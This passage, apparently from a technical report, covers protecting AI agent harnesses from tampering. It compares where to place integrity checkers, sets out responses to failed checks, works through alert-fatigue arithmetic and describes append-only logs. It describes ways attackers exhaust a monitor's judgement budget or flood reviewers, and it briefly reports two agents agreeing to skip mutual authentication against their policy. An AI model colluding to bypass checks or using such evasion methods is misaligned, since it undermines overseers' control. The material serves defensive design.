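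Tools that each pass their own check may still be dangerous in combination. A tool that reads customer records and one that sends email can together leak the records. Kurtz and Krawiecka also point out that a measured program with a fixed sequence of steps behaves predictably, but an agent's model decides what to do as it goes. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) therefore describes a system for supercomputers that attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job.

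Most of this work is at an early stage:

| Work | What exists |
|---|---|
| Bodea and colleagues | Prototype on real enclave hardware |
| *Attested Tool-Server Admission* | Software gate for one agent, Enclawed |
| Sokolov | Small experiment with an imitation chip |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | Simulation with all checks in one process |
| Kurtz and Krawiecka on measured tools | Proposal |
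| *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* on cancelling credentials | Proposal |

Ordinary code, rather than a language model, should decide whether to demand a signed record, whatever hardware the checker runs on. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite an experiment in which two agents were supposed to authenticate each other but agreed to authenticate only one of them, against their stated policy.

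### Choosing a placement

The table shows which attackers can't alter the checker in each placement. It assumes a sandbox confines the agent and its commands, so planted text or a changed test can't reach the checker's files.

| Placement | Attackers who can't alter it | Main cost | What it must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | Content writer, project writer, supplier of a remote server | Almost none | The harness, its plug-ins and every program under the account |
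| Separate process, same account | The same three, even if they control the model completely | A more complex program | The checker and every other program under the account |
| Separate account | All except the host administrator | Administrator has to install and update it | The operating system and its administrators |
| Separate machine | All five, unless they also control that machine | Network dependence and another machine to run | The machine's operator; for actions on the laptop, also the laptop |
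| Protected hardware | All five, within the limits of the hardware | Special hardware and new reference values after each update | The chip maker, the verifier and the measured program |

A supplier's code that runs on the laptop without a sandbox counts as a same-account process here. The last two rows do not cover availability, since a host administrator can disconnect the laptop or switch off the protected program.

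For the example agent, running the checker under a separate account seems the best starting point. This needs no new hardware and protects the checker from the malicious packages and plug-ins that a developer is most likely to install by accident. The separate machine is worth adding for the ticket system's own rules and for the log.

### Four responses to a failed check

The safest response is to block whatever depends on the failed check, but this can stop all work. Claude Code has an option that makes it refuse to start unless it can fetch fresh settings from Anthropic's server. If that server fails while the option is on, nobody in the organisation can start the program. With the option off, Claude Code uses its stored copy of the settings. If it has no copy, it starts without those settings and shows a warning in interactive sessions.

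The harness can instead **reduce permissions** and continue. If one tool's definition has changed, it can withhold that tool and leave the others available. Claude Code does something similar with its stored settings. It applies most of them immediately but withholds those that could redirect its connection, such as a proxy address, until the server has confirmed them. Otherwise, a tampered copy of the settings could interfere with the request that would reveal the tampering.

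**Restoring a trusted copy** gets the agent working again quickly. OpenParallax saves the affected file before a destructive action so the user can restore it later. By default it keeps up to 100 copies for up to 30 days. SafeHarness also has a step that restores earlier state. Restoring files or state cannot recall a sent email or a published message.

The harness has to restore the latest approved copy, or it will bring back an old version of the settings. It should keep the altered file as evidence and report the change, because repairing the file silently could hide a break-in. After an attack like the npm campaign, restoring the settings alone is not enough.

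**Asking a person** makes sense when the change could be legitimate and that person can tell whether it is. For instance, the developer may know that the ticket system's supplier announced a new feature this week. If nobody is available, the agent has to continue without the disputed item.

In the example, these responses could fit together as follows:

| What fails | First response | What follows |
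|---|---|---|
| Signature on the settings file | Ask before every command | Restore the version on the maintainers' server and report the change |
| Hash of a ticket tool's definition | Withhold that tool | Show the developer the changed words |
| Memory doesn't match its root | Start without memory | Restore the last version that matched |
| Attestation of the laptop | Ticket system refuses the agent's token | A person examines the laptop |

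### Ten thousand harmless alerts for one attack

Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000 legitimate changes to their state each week, and an attacker makes one malicious change every ten weeks. If every change raises an alert, reviewers see about 10,000 harmless alerts for each real one. Spending 30 seconds on each alert takes more than eight hours a week, and a reviewer who approves everything without looking is right 99.99% of the time.

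The number of harmless alerts depends on the share of legitimate changes that trigger one:

| Legitimate changes that raise an alert | Harmless alerts per week | Harmless alerts per malicious change |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 36% | 360 | 3,600 |
| 1% | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 1 in ten weeks | 1 |

The second row uses the error rate of OpenParallax's strictest configuration, though Fokou measured it on actions and not on changes to state. More generally, if f is the share of legitimate changes that raise an alert and d the chance of detecting the malicious one, the share of alerts that are real is

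d / (d + 10,000 f).

With d = 90% and f = 1%, more than 99% of alerts are false alarms, even though a check with those rates sounds accurate.

The company can reduce f by using what it knows about each kind of state. Most of the 1,000 changes are probably notes and messages that the harness saved itself. If a service under another account records those writes, the service needs to raise an alert only when a file changes without a matching record. Changes to the settings file are rare enough that the maintainers can review each one.

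Kurtz and Krawiecka propose ranking requests by how sensitive the data is, whether the action can be undone, how unusual it is and how well it fits the task. A model isolated from the agent would then examine the risky requests, and only those that don't seem to fit the task would be refused or sent to a person. They haven't tested the scores, so nobody knows how many alerts this would avoid or how many attacks it would miss.

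### Attackers who want a check to fail

An attacker may trigger alerts to stop the team's work or to tire the reviewers before the real attack. The operator of the ticket server, for example, could reword a tool's description every hour. OpenParallax limits how often it asks the user and treats silence as a refusal. This protects the user's attention, but a flood of requests could use up the limit and leave legitimate actions without an answer.

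OpenParallax limits its separate model to 100 judgements a day, which creates a similar problem. An attacker could use these up with unclear but harmless actions and then attempt a harmful one. With no judgements left, the engine has to either refuse the actions that would have gone to that model or let them through with less scrutiny. Fokou says the rules, patterns and classifier are safe on their own, but the separate model stopped 73 of the 280 attacks in his test.

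A failed check disrupts less work if its consequences apply only to the item that failed. If a ticket server's tool definitions keep changing, the harness can suspend that server for the day and send one combined alert, while the developer keeps working with the other tools. If a project file fails its check repeatedly, the maintainers can find out who keeps changing it. Weakening the check after repeated failures would help an attacker, who could cause failures on purpose to get it weakened.

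### Logs that the attacker can't rewrite

After a failed check, someone has to find out what the agent did and when the change happened. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists tamper-evident logs covering several sessions as something agents still lack.

OpenParallax records every proposed action and every decision in a hash chain, and the engine blocks the agent from accessing the file. As with the conversation history, the chain reveals a rewrite only if the attacker can't change the latest hash. Sokolov compares such a log to one that an aircraft's crew write themselves, and proposes tying each entry to a hardware record of the software that produced it.

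The simplest protection for the example agent is a log on another machine that accepts new entries but has no command for changing or deleting old ones. The harness should send each entry before carrying out the action it describes, because an attacker could otherwise act first and block the entry. If the laptop sends a short signal every minute, the team can tell when it stops reporting, though a missing signal could also mean a lost connection. The log will contain file names and parts of messages, so the team has to restrict who can read it.

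*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes that tool suppliers sign a record of each tool's definition, version and dependencies and add it to a shared public log, which the harness checks before every call. If everyone can inspect the same log, a supplier can't quietly send one customer a different definition from the one it publishes.

A protected log contains only what the harness or another program reported, so it can miss attacks such as TrustFall that start before logging begins. An attacker who takes over the harness can also send false entries from then on, but can't remove earlier ones. Investigators can use those earlier entries to see which files and credentials the agent used before the takeover.
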